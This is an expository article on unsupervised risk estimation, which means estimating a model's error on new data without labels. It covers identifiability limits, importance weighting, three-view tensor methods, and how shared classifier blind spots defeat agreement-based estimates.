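# Unsupervised risk estimation: measuring a model's error on new data without labels

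## The problem, and why it needs an assumption

Unsupervised risk estimation, a problem in statistics and machine learning, means estimating how often or how badly a predictive model errs on new data without knowing the correct answers. The problem arises when people use a model outside the setting where it was trained. For example, a hospital that adopts another hospital's diagnostic model can run thousands of its own patients' records through it, but often has no quick way to find out which diagnoses are right.

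Some vocabulary first. The correct answer for an input is its label. A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, given the label, and the risk is the average loss over a distribution, that is, over some source of inputs and labels:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(y, f(x))]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its label and $L$ the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The training distribution is the source of the model's labeled training data, the test distribution is the source of the new data it is applied to, and distributional shift is any difference between the two distributions. The task is to estimate a fixed model's risk on the test distribution, given unlabeled inputs from that distribution.

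Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) posed the problem in this form in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, for practical reasons. Hospitals may release a model but withhold the private records it was trained on, consultancies sell predictors as black boxes, and a model trained on last year's data has to work on this year's. Steinhardt and Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* credits the 2010 paper with this formulation.

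### One classifier and two classes

The simplest estimator in the 2010 paper takes two lines of algebra. Suppose there are two classes, and someone knows from other records that a share $p_1$ of the test inputs belongs to class 1. (Disease frequencies are one of the paper's examples.) Suppose also that the classifier is right with the same probability $\theta$ on both classes. Run it on the unlabeled inputs and count the share $q$ that it puts in class 2. That share consists of class 1 inputs it got wrong and class 2 inputs it got right:

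$$q = p_1(1-\theta) + (1-p_1)\theta$$

Solving for the accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{p_1 - q}{2p_1 - 1}$$

With $p_1 = 0.75$ and $q = 0.35$, the accuracy is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, computed without test labels. A perfect classifier would put 25 percent of the inputs in class 2, so the extra 10 percentage points must come from errors.

At $p_1 = 0.5$ the formula becomes zero divided by zero. When the classes are equally common, a classifier with equal error rates puts half the inputs in each class whether it is perfect or guessing at random, so $q$ carries no information about accuracy. Close to 0.5, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in $q$. At $p_1 = 0.55$, a one-point error in $q$ becomes a ten-point error in the accuracy, compared with two points at 0.75. A wrong value of $p_1$ also distorts the estimate. In the example above, assuming $p_1 = 0.70$ would give an accuracy of 0.875,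 and assuming 0.80 would give 0.75, so the guess closer to 0.5 produces the larger error. Donmez and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

Without the assumption of equal error rates, $q$ does not determine the accuracy. If the classifier's accuracy is $a_1$ on class 1 and $a_2$ on class 2, the observed $q = 0.35$ fixes only $0.75a_1 - 0.25a_2 = 0.40$, and the overall accuracy could be anything from 40 to 90 percent. The accuracy is then not identifiable, meaning that the observable data and the stated assumptions do not fix it even if the data are unlimited. Donmez and colleagues prove this. They also prove that the accuracy can be recovered with a second unlabeled dataset that has different class frequencies but the same kinds of input within each class, such as patients from a region where the disease is more common. This dataset supplies another equation in $a_1$ and $a_2$,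 and the two equations have one solution. For example, if half the patients in the second dataset belong to class 1 and the classifier puts half of all the patients in class 2, then $a_1 = a_2$, and both are 0.80.

Donmez and colleagues tested their approach on Amazon product reviews. Classifiers learned to tell positive from negative reviews from 300 examples in one product category and were then tested on other categories, where the share of positive reviews was known to be 75 percent. Using the training error as the estimate missed the true error rate by 22 to 30 points on average, depending on the category, while the estimate made without labels missed by 4 to 8. This large improvement is slightly puzzling because the experiment allowed unequal error rates. By the paper's proof, a single dataset should not have been enough to determine them, and the description of the experiment mentions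 no second one. A joint version, which estimates several classifiers at once, missed by 8 to 10 points. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one classifier's answer carries no further information about another's. Donmez and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the failure of that assumption.

### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the matter alone

No method works without some assumption, because the labels on the new inputs could follow any rule. For example, if a company's managers decide that newsletters count as spam, the spam filter's error rate jumps even though the unlabeled emails look the same as before.

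*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for identifying a classifier's accuracy without test labels. Suppose an evaluator has full knowledge of the training distribution, including labels, and of the test inputs. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumed limits on the shift, leaves only one possible probability for each label given each input (Proposition 1). If it does, the evaluator can compute the error from those probabilities. Otherwise, at least two sets of label probabilities, A and B, fit everything the evaluator knows but differ on some inputs. With two labels, 0 and 1, consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever A gives label 1 a higher probability than B does, and 1 wherever A gives it a lower probability.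 Its error is higher under A than under B, and the evaluator cannot tell which set is correct.

The proposition concerns an "arbitrary classifier", so estimating risk can still be easier than predicting labels when we assume something about the classifier. The 2010 estimator, for example, assumes that the classifier's error rates are equal, which lets it recover accuracy without determining the label of any single input. Without a restriction on the classifier, we have to restrict the shift.

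Two restrictions are common. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given an input does not. Under label shift, the label frequencies change but the inputs typical of each label do not. Either one is enough to fix the error (covariate shift with the proviso that every kind of test input also occurs in training). The trouble is that the same data can fit both. In the example that Garg and colleagues give, the inputs of each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves mix in one proportion in training and in another at test time. The new mixture is compatible with covariate shift and with label shift, and the implied errors differ. (They claim this for every classifier, which is a little too strong. If the training classes are equally common and the classifier cuts midway between the curves, the two errors agree.)

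Suppose half the patients in the training data are sick, and 90 percent of the sick patients and 30 percent of the healthy ones cough. A model that predicts a patient is sick exactly when the patient coughs is wrong for 20 percent of them. In the training data 60 percent of patients cough, but in a new clinic only 36 percent do.

| What changed | What it implies about the clinic | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
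| Label shift | 10 percent of patients are sick, and three coughers in four are healthy | 28 percent |
| Covariate shift | Three coughers in four are still sick, and coughing has become rarer | 17 percent |

So the model has become either worse or better, and we could not tell which even with unlimited unlabeled patient data. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data. Garg and colleagues conclude from the same difficulty that no single method, including their own estimator, average thresholded confidence, can work for all shifts.

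A learning algorithm can be allowed to decline to answer when the test inputs look unfavorable. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the algorithm receives labeled training data and unlabeled test inputs, and either returns a classifier with an error guarantee or rejects. The definition requires it to accept, with high probability, when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so it cannot simply always reject. But the guarantee still depends on a quantity that unlabeled inputs do not reveal. In the follow-up *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), the benchmark includes this quantity, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both distributions.

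In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study how many labels are needed for a related problem, where a classifier returns a set of plausible labels and must be reliable on each class separately. Under unrestricted shift, even unlimited unlabeled test inputs don't determine the right cutoff for each class. Finding the cutoffs for $K$ classes to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $K \log K / \varepsilon^2$ labeled test examples.

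Labels are hard to replace even when the data distribution has not shifted. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers an evaluator whose labeled examples were also available to the model's builder, as when a public benchmark ends up in the training data. The evaluator may draw fresh unlabeled inputs from the same distribution and query the model on them. Theorem 10 shows that if, with constant probability, the labeled examples fail to determine the labeling rule, the evaluator's error cannot shrink to zero, however many unlabeled inputs it has. To see why, suppose the builder picks at random one of the rules that fit the labels and uses it as the model. The model's error is zero only if that rule is the true one, but the evaluator sees the same thing either way. For parity functions on $d$ bits, which indicate whether a chosen subset of the bits contains an odd number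 of ones, determining the rule takes on the order of $d$ labeled examples.

The problem goes away with fresh labels that the model's builder never had. The number needed depends on the precision wanted, not on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 740 labels are enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Anyone who can collect that many for each new test distribution should probably do so. Label-free methods are for cases where labels are too slow or expensive to get, or where the distribution keeps changing.

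### Importance weighting and its limit

Under covariate shift, the standard tool is importance weighting. It multiplies the loss on each labeled training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, the ratio of how common the example's input is in the test distribution to how common it was in training.

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\, L(y, f(x))\right]$$

In the clinic, coughers fell from 60 to 36 percent of patients, so each gets a weight of 0.6. Patients without a cough rose from 40 to 64 percent, so each gets a weight of 1.6. On the training data, the model was wrong about healthy coughers (15 percent of patients) and sick patients without a cough (5 percent). The weighted error is therefore 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.17, as in the table. Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead, 0.2 for sick patients and 1.8 for healthy ones, and the weighted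 error is 0.15 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.28. The evaluator can work out the new proportions of sick and healthy patients without labels, because only one mix of the two produces 36 percent coughers.

Reweighting works well with two kinds of patient, but it becomes unreliable when an input is rare in training and common in the test data. Suppose that some kind of input makes up one in a thousand training examples and half of the test data. Each such example gets a weight of 500, so out of 10,000 labeled examples, about ten determine half of the estimate. If the input never occurred in training, there is nothing to reweight. The variance is controlled when the ratio is bounded, as *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes, but this requires the shift to be modest, and Steinhardt and Liang object that the method tolerates only small departures from the training distribution.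 A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power between zero and one, which pulls them toward one. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), this lowers the variance but weakens the correction, and the best compromise depends on unknowns such as the severity of the shift.

### The argument from safety

Variance is at least visible. In the June 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Steinhardt, were more worried about errors that give no sign that anything is wrong. Some of them had seen speech recognizers trained on clean speech mistranscribe noisy speech with high confidence. A safety check that relies on such a model, for instance to judge whether a route is clear, can fail without warning.

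They therefore object to assuming covariate shift. The assumption is very strong and untestable, so a system built on it can fail silently. In the clinic, an evaluator who wrongly assumed covariate shift would report an error rate of 17 percent when the true rate was 28 percent, and no amount of unlabeled data would reveal the mistake.

Amodei and colleagues suggest partially specified models as an alternative, which make assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and leave the rest open. Their example is a linear regression in which the noise averages zero at every input but can otherwise have any distribution. This is enough to recover the coefficients, which still minimize the squared error when the distribution of inputs changes. Unsupervised risk estimation can take a similar approach by modeling only the model's errors. Steinhardt and Liang's method, for example, assumes that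 the input splits into three parts that are conditionally independent given the label. Amodei and colleagues consider such independence assumptions typically more testable than covariate shift, because they don't concern only the unseen label.

Risk estimation can also succeed when accurate prediction is impossible. If the test data look nothing like the training data, the model may be unable to predict accurately, but the estimator only has to output a high risk. A diagnostic model that fails in a new clinic does far less harm if the staff know not to rely on it.

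Amodei and colleagues connect this to the idea of a contract in software engineering, a stated condition under which a component will behave as promised. The implicit contract for most machine learning systems is that they work if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rarely true. With a partially specified model, the distributions have to match only on the parts that the model specifies. They acknowledge that such models had been developed mostly in econometrics, and that they might work only in simple situations or yield only cautious predictions.

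The experiment it proposes is to train a state-of-the-art speech recognizer on a standard dataset, then get it to produce well-calibrated results on noisy and accented speech without performing worse on the original data. The recognizer may often be wrong on the new speech, but its stated confidence should match how often it is right. The larger goal is a single methodology that consistently estimates, or at least bounds, a model's performance on novel test distributions, across tasks as different as speech recognition, sentiment analysis and computer vision.

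## How the three-view method works

When several signals point to the same label, they are usually right, and when they conflict, at least one is wrong. Measuring how often they agree requires no labels. If the signals err independently, their agreement rates determine how accurate each one is, and Steinhardt and Liang base their risk estimate on this fact.

### Three classifiers without labels

Suppose three classifiers classify the same unlabeled test inputs, which belong to two equally common classes. Each classifier is equally accurate on both classes, and the classifiers' errors are independent. Classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the inputs, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent.

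Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let $b$ be twice a classifier's accuracy minus one, which makes it 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong. A little algebra then gives

$$\text{agreement}_{12} = \frac{1 + b_1 b_2}{2}$$

so doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one yields the product of two $b$'s. The three products are $b_1b_2 = 0.48$, $b_1b_3 = 0.32$ and $b_2b_3 = 0.24$. Multiplying the two that contain $b_1$ and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves

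$$b_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $b_1 = 0.8$, $b_2 = 0.6$ and $b_3 = 0.4$, and the accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 percent. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to estimate the accuracy of noisy sources of training labels, such as crowd workers and hand-written rules. The formula doesn't use class frequencies, so it works when the classes are split 50-50, where Donmez and colleagues' formula for a single classifier fails.

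Flipping the sign of every $b$ leaves all three products unchanged, so accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent fit the data exactly as well as 90, 80 and 70. Only outside knowledge can rule out the lower set. Fu and colleagues assume that the sources are better than random on average.

With two classifiers, even that assumption is not enough. We would know only that $b_1b_2 = 0.48$, which fits accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, 100 and 74 percent, or about 85 percent for both.

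The idea is much older than the name "unsupervised risk estimation". *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of people who fill in patient records when the patient's true condition is unknown. According to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), the data came from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The model gives each rater a separate probability for every combination of true and reported grade, so a rater's error rate can depend on the true grade. The EM algorithm starts from a guess at each patient's true grade, computes the raters' error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

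Walter and Irwig count unknowns to show why at least three raters are needed. With two classes, each rater has two error rates, and the frequency of the condition is also unknown. With two raters, there are five unknowns, but their answers can combine in only four ways. The shares of those combinations add up to one, so the data provide only three independent numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. The minimum is still three when there are more classes.

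In one application, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lung's lining. No definitive diagnosis was available. If the readers' errors were independent, about 5 percent of the men had the condition, and the readers missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the cases, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given miss rates of only 15, 25 and 16 percent, because a man with the condition would count as healthy if two readers missed it.

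### The three-view assumption

Dawid and Skene's model suits a classifier that outputs one of $k$ answers, since a $k \times k$ table of probabilities fully describes its behavior. But people often train and judge models by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90 percent and 4.6 when it is 1 percent, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It depends on $k$ scores, each of which can be any number. The number of examples needed to model the full distribution of these scores grows exponentially with $k$. Assuming a convenient shape for the distribution would reduce that number, but a wrong assumption would make the risk estimate wrong.

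Steinhardt and Liang avoid both problems with the method of moments. A moment is an average of a quantity, or of a product of quantities, over a distribution. The method works out how the moments depend on the unknowns, measures the moments in data, and solves for the unknowns. Janzamin, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, trace it to Pearson, who in 1894 used six moments to separate a mixture of two bell curves. For risk estimation, the useful equation is

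$$\mathbb{E}[f_1 f_2 \mid y] = \mathbb{E}[f_1 \mid y]\;\mathbb{E}[f_2 \mid y]$$

It holds for any two scores that are conditionally independent given the label $y$, whatever their distributions look like.

The three-view assumption has two parts. The test input $x$ must split into three views, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, that are conditionally independent given the label. And the loss must have the form

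$$L = A(x) - f_1(x_1, y) - f_2(x_2, y) - f_3(x_3, y)$$

where $f_v(x_v, y)$ is the score that view $v$ gives to class $y$, and $A(x)$ does not depend on the label. The views might be the text, audio and video of a clip. (If there are more than three, we can merge some of them.)

The second part restricts the model. With the log loss, it holds if the model scores each class from each view separately, adds up each class's scores and turns the totals into probabilities with a softmax. $A$ is then the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated totals. Each view can have its own neural network, but a network that mixes the views in its early layers generally doesn't qualify. Neither part limits how far the test distribution may be from the training distribution.

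Because the loss is a sum, its average needs only the average of each term. Steinhardt and Liang collect these averages in a conditional risk matrix $M_v$ for each view. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average score that view $v$ gives to class $i$ when the true class is $j$. If class $j$ has frequency $\pi_j$, the risk is

$$R = \mathbb{E}[A(x)] - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j \sum_{v=1}^{3} (M_v)_{jj}$$

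As an example of the formula, the three classifiers above can be treated as views of one model. View 1 gives a score of 2 to the class it picks, views 2 and 3 give a score of 1, and each gives the other class 0. The average of $A$, computed from the model's outputs on the unlabeled inputs, is 3.53. The true class's average total score, computed from the accuracies recovered from the agreement rates, is 2 × 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.30. The log loss is the difference, 0.23, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives both classes 50 percent.

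The combined model's error rate is not a sum over views, so the formula does not give it directly, but we can bound it using the log loss. When the model picks the wrong class, it has given the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the log loss is at least 0.69. Since the average log loss is 0.23, the error rate is at most 0.23 / 0.69, or about 34 percent. The bound is loose in this example, where the actual error rate is about 10 percent.

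### From averages to the risk

The algorithm has to find the matrices $M_v$ and the frequencies $\pi_j$ without labels. It begins by running the model on the unlabeled inputs and recording each view's list of $k$ scores. Then it averages the scores, the products of scores from two views, and the products of scores from all three. With ten classes, the triple products fill a 10 × 10 × 10 table. Conditional independence gives this table a simple structure:

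$$\mathbb{E}[f_1(x_1,a)\, f_2(x_2,b)\, f_3(x_3,c)] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, (M_1)_{aj}\, (M_2)_{bj}\, (M_3)_{cj}$$

The left side is measurable, and the right side is a sum with one term for each true class. Splitting a tensor (a table with three or more dimensions) into such terms is called tensor decomposition.

Janzamin and colleagues use exam marks to explain why the third dimension matters. If marks depend on verbal and quantitative ability, a table of marks by student and subject is the sum of a verbal part and a quantitative part. But many different pairs of parts add up to the same table, so we can't tell who is best at quantitative work. If every exam has a written and an oral half, the table gains a third dimension, and under mild conditions only one pair of parts fits, though their order and scale are still undetermined. In risk estimation, the parts correspond to the classes,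 and the averages of single scores and pairs determine the scale.

Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, give a way to compute the parts, which Steinhardt and Liang's proof uses. Let $P$ be the table of average products of scores from views 1 and 2. Let $P_c$ be the same table with every product also multiplied by view 3's score for class $c$. If the matrices are invertible,

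$$P_c P^{-1} = M_1 \begin{pmatrix} (M_3)_{c1} & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & (M_3)_{ck} \end{pmatrix} M_1^{-1}$$

View 2 and the class frequencies cancel out. The numbers on the diagonal are the eigenvalues of the matrix on the left, which any linear algebra package can compute. They are view 3's average scores for class $c$, one for each true class. We can find the other entries in the same way, then solve for the class frequencies $\pi$ using the overall averages of view 1's scores, which equal $M_1\pi$.

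The algorithm now has a set of unnamed classes, which it matches to the model's classes in the way that gives the lowest risk. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible matchings, but a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one for $k$ classes in a number of steps proportional to $k^3$. Putting the result into the formula for $R$ gives the estimated risk.

### The optimistic risk

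The algorithm guesses that the class names giving the lowest risk are the correct ones. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that has learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. If the two digits swap definitions at test time and nothing else changes, every answer becomes wrong, but the unlabeled images look the same. The algorithm therefore estimates the optimistic risk, the lowest risk obtainable by renaming the classes.

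The optimistic risk equals the true risk if, for each true class, the correct label has the lowest average loss. Otherwise it can be too low, but never too high. For example, if a shift lowers the accuracies of three two-class classifiers to 40, 30 and 20 percent, their agreement rates are the same as for accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent. The method would report the higher accuracies because they imply lower risk. It can therefore miss a severe failure in which the model systematically confuses classes with each other.

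### How many examples it takes

Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that, under the three-view assumption, the algorithm recovers the matrices and the class frequencies, up to the order of the classes, to within an error $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of unlabeled examples it needs is

$$m = \text{poly}\left(k,\ \frac{1}{\pi_{\min}},\ \frac{1}{\lambda},\ \tau\right) \cdot \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

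where "poly" stands for some polynomial. The last factor is the ordinary price of precision, and halving the error takes four times as many examples. More classes, a larger $k$, mean more unknowns. The frequency of the rarest class, $\pi_{\min}$, matters because the sample has to contain enough examples of that class. The average sum of the squared scores is $\tau$, and large scores make for noisier averages.

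The remaining quantity, $\lambda$, is the smallest singular value of the conditional risk matrices and measures how well the views separate the classes. If any view gives two classes the same average scores, $\lambda$ is zero and no amount of data is enough. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, small measurement errors can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that classifier 3 in the three-classifier example is right only 55 percent of the time, so that it agrees with classifier 1 on 54 percent of inputs and with classifier 2 on 53 percent. If we measure its agreement with classifier 2 as 52 percent, the estimated accuracy of classifier 1 rises from 90 to 99 percent.

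The formula does not include the size of the input, the number of model parameters, or the distance between the training and test distributions, which is an advantage over importance weighting. The polynomial can be large, though, because the proof relies on a bound from Anandkumar and colleagues that involves the tenth power of $k$, which is ten billion for ten classes. In the preprint, Steinhardt and Liang describe the dependence on $k$ as roughly cubic in practice. The theorem helps an evaluator understand what makes the problem hard, but it's not much help in deciding how many examples to collect.

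### Sequences and learning

The method also covers some tasks where the output is a sequence, such as labeling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. There are too many possible label sequences to treat each one as a class. But if the test data follow a hidden Markov model, in which each label depends directly only on the one before it and each word only on its own label, then the earlier words, the current word and the later words are three views of the current label. For a model with the matching structure, the log loss of the whole sequence splits into terms that involve one label or two neighboring labels. The algorithm estimates the average of each term separately, then combines them. It leaves out the first and last labels, which have words on only one side.

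An estimate of the risk can also serve as a training target. In logistic regression, each class's score is a weighted sum of features of the input, and the risk takes the form

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[A(\theta; x)] - \theta^\top \bar\phi$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\bar\phi$ the average of the features that go with the correct label. Only $\bar\phi$ depends on the unseen labels, and it is the same for every choice of weights. Steinhardt and Liang estimate it with the same tensor decomposition and then choose the weights that minimize the risk, which is a convex problem and so has no false minima. This takes roughly $d$ times as many examples as estimating the risk of one fixed model, where $d$ is the number of weights. Learning with labels costs more than evaluation by the same factor.

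Training also requires the names of the classes. Steinhardt and Liang get them from a seed model, an initial model whose optimistic risk equals its true risk. It can be inaccurate as long as it can tell which class is which on average. A few labeled examples, or labeled data from a related setting, can be enough to train one.

### The experiment

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they modified so that the three-view assumption would hold. To make each image, they picked a digit, drew three images of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. The three sets of pixels are independent given the digit. Sets taken from a single image would not be, because all its pixels come from the same pen stroke. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm works with a realistic amount of data when its assumption is true, but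 not whether natural inputs satisfy that assumption.

One experiment estimated the risk of a model trained on 10,000 undistorted images, using 10,000 unlabeled test images. Each test image was dimmed by an amount that depended on the pixel's distance from the center, with the distortion strength ranging from 0 to 10. A standard tensor decomposition gave a first estimate of the matrices, which was then adjusted to fit the measured averages more closely.

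Steinhardt and Liang compared their method with two simple estimates. The first, validation error, is the model's error on held-out undistorted images. It is correct if the training and test distributions are the same, but it does not use the test images, so it cannot change with the distortion. The second, predictive entropy, is the log loss implied by the model's own probabilities. It uses the test images but is correct only if the model is well calibrated. Steinhardt and Liang report that their method estimated the risk accurately across the range of distortions, and slightly better with the final adjustment than without it.

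They also retrained the model on the unlabeled test images, using the original model as the seed. At small distortions the retrained model did worse than the original, probably because the averages from 10,000 images were too noisy. At larger distortions it did far better than the original and performed close to a model trained with labels on the distorted images.

In a further run, they trained the seed model on only 300 labeled images. The results were generally good but more variable, seemingly because the conditional risk matrices were closer to the degenerate case where the classes look alike. The tensor decomposition sometimes started from a bad solution, in which case they trained a different seed model with a smaller step size. In practice, a user would have to detect this failure without labels.

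## What happens when errors are shared

Steinhardt and Liang built their test images so that the three views would be independent. One of the paper's six reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asked how realistic this assumption is, whether it can be tested, how much less accurate the estimate becomes when it fails, and why the experiments used only one dataset. The reviewer thought that, for logistic regression, it was roughly the assumption made by the naive Bayes classifier, that features are independent given the class, "which almost never holds". Another reviewer objected to the paper's description of its assumptions as "surprisingly weak". For example, if the features of each class follow a joint bell curve, every correlation between features in different views must be exactly zero. A more favorable reviewer found the assumptions "somewhat mild".

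Steinhardt and Liang call the assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and their preprint ends with two open questions that now have partial answers. The first is whether the risk can still be estimated when the views are somewhat dependent, and how many views that would take. The second is whether two independent views give at least an upper bound on the risk.

### A shared blind spot

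An invented example shows how large the error can be. Three classifiers sort inputs into two equally common classes. On a fifth of the inputs, all three are wrong. On the rest, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each classifier's true accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent.

Any two of the classifiers agree on all the blind-spot inputs and on 82 percent of the others, so their agreement rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.856. The three-classifier formula then gives $b^2 = 0.712$ and an accuracy of about 92 percent. The estimated error rate is about 8 percent, but the true rate is 28 percent, because every shared mistake raises the agreement rate and therefore the estimated accuracy.

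With three classifiers, the evaluator has no way to notice. Three agreement rates determine three accuracies, and nothing is left over for a check. A fourth classifier with the same blind spot adds three more agreement rates, and under independence these have to satisfy equations such as

$$(b_1b_2)(b_3b_4) = (b_1b_3)(b_2b_4)$$

But every product of two $b$'s is 0.712, so all of these checks pass. The fault is detectable only in the fourth-order moment, which is the average product of all four answers when the classes are coded as +1 and −1. If the errors were independent, this moment would be $0.712^2 = 0.507$, but it is actually $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8^4 = 0.528$. The evaluator would need about 2,000 unlabeled inputs for this gap to reach twice its standard error.

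A small change to the example removes even that clue. Suppose that on the blind-spot inputs, each classifier is wrong 90 percent of the time, independently, instead of always. The true accuracy is now 74 percent, but the answers look exactly like those of independent classifiers that are 90 percent accurate, however many classifiers there are and whatever statistic we compute. This is because the classifiers are independent given a shared misconception, which matches the true label on only 80 percent of inputs.

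*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) describes the same ambiguity. In its model, classifiers depend on hidden sources, and if the only source equals the true label, the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's. We cannot tell from unlabeled data whether the source equals the label. So Amodei and colleagues were right that independence has testable consequences, but passing the tests doesn't establish that the errors are independent.

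### An upper bound from two views

The published version of Steinhardt and Liang's paper says that two views generally leave the risk unidentifiable, though an upper bound may be possible. For the error rate, there is a short argument for one. Fix the true class. The chance that two conditionally independent classifiers agree is then an average of the first classifier's answer probabilities, weighted by how often the second gives each answer. An average can't exceed its largest term. If the first classifier's most frequent answer for each class is the correct one, the largest term is its accuracy on that class, and so

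$$\text{error rate} \le \text{disagreement rate}$$

Two such classifiers that agree on 74 percent of inputs are each at least 74 percent accurate.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, credit a 2001 paper by Dasgupta and others with a bound of this kind, which uses pairwise agreement to bound error rates when errors are independent. The argument above does not carry over to the log loss, which can be arbitrarily large on a single input. It also depends on independence. In the blind-spot example, where errors are not independent, the classifiers disagree on 14.4 percent of inputs but are wrong on 28 percent.

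### Replacing independence with something weaker

More work has addressed dependent views, and Steinhardt and Liang proposed one solution themselves. People write the digit 4 in more than one way, and if one view shows a particular style, the other views probably show it too. The views are then dependent given the digit, but they may be independent given both the digit and the style. The paper calls this combination of digit and style a mediating variable, and it must determine the label. If one of the ten digits has two styles, there are eleven combinations. The method then needs eleven scores from each view, so the user has to add one that differs, on average, between the two styles. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

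The repair works for subclasses that the user can anticipate, but it wouldn't fix the blind spot. Even if the algorithm separated the blind-spot inputs into their own categories, those categories would have no names. Choosing the names that give the lowest risk would count all of these inputs as correct, and the estimated accuracy would be 0.20 + 0.72, or 92 percent again.

*Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon, 2011) estimates a linear classifier's risk without using views. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of features, often thousands of them. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a sum tends toward a bell curve even when the features are dependent, provided the dependence is limited. In a document, for example, a word's appearance may depend on some other words but not on most. The method assumes that the scores within each class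 follow a bell curve and that the evaluator knows the class frequencies, which must be unequal, though in principle it is enough to know which class is more common. The method fits two bell curves to the unlabeled scores and computes the average loss from them.

The assumption that each class's scores form a bell curve looked reasonable on text, digits and faces, except perhaps for models that set most weights to zero. Steinhardt and Liang saw this work as a reason for optimism, since the sum of many somewhat dependent views would also follow a bell curve. A blind spot breaks the assumption because the scores of each class then form two humps, one of them on the wrong side. Yet the histogram of all scores together can still form two clean bell curves. The 2011 paper recommends comparing this histogram with the fitted curves, but that check could miss the problem.

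Platanios and colleagues keep the agreement rates but allow dependent errors. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of two classifiers and $e_{12}$ the rate at which both are wrong. For two classes,

$$\text{agreement}_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}$$

Each group of two or more classifiers gives one such equation, but there are always more unknown error rates than equations. Three classifiers, for example, give four equations with seven unknowns. The method picks the solution in which the errors are least dependent, by minimizing the squared differences between each joint error rate and the product of the individual error rates.

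On two real datasets, the method's estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. One dataset came from NELL, which learns categories such as "city" from web text. Its classifiers use different evidence, such as the spelling of a name or the words around it. The method does well when errors are nearly independent. With the three blind-spot classifiers, however, a solution with independent errors fits the agreement rates perfectly, so the method selects it and returns 92 percent.

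Jaffe and colleagues try to find the dependence first. In their model, each classifier is an imperfect copy of one hidden source, and only the sources are independent given the label. Their motivating case is a contest to detect mutations in DNA, with more than 100 classifiers from different labs, where whole groups of classifiers erred together. To find such groups, they compute the covariance $r_{ij}$ of every two classifiers' answers, which measures how strongly the answers vary together. Four classifiers with four different sources satisfy

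$$r_{ij}\,r_{kl} = r_{il}\,r_{kj}$$

For each pair $i$ and $j$, the algorithm adds up the violations of this equation over all choices of $k$ and $l$. A large total suggests that the two share a source. On contest data with known labels, the dependencies it found without using the labels resembled the real ones.

This works only if there are several groups to compare. The equation also holds when three or more of the four classifiers share a source, so it cannot reveal a mistake common to the whole ensemble.

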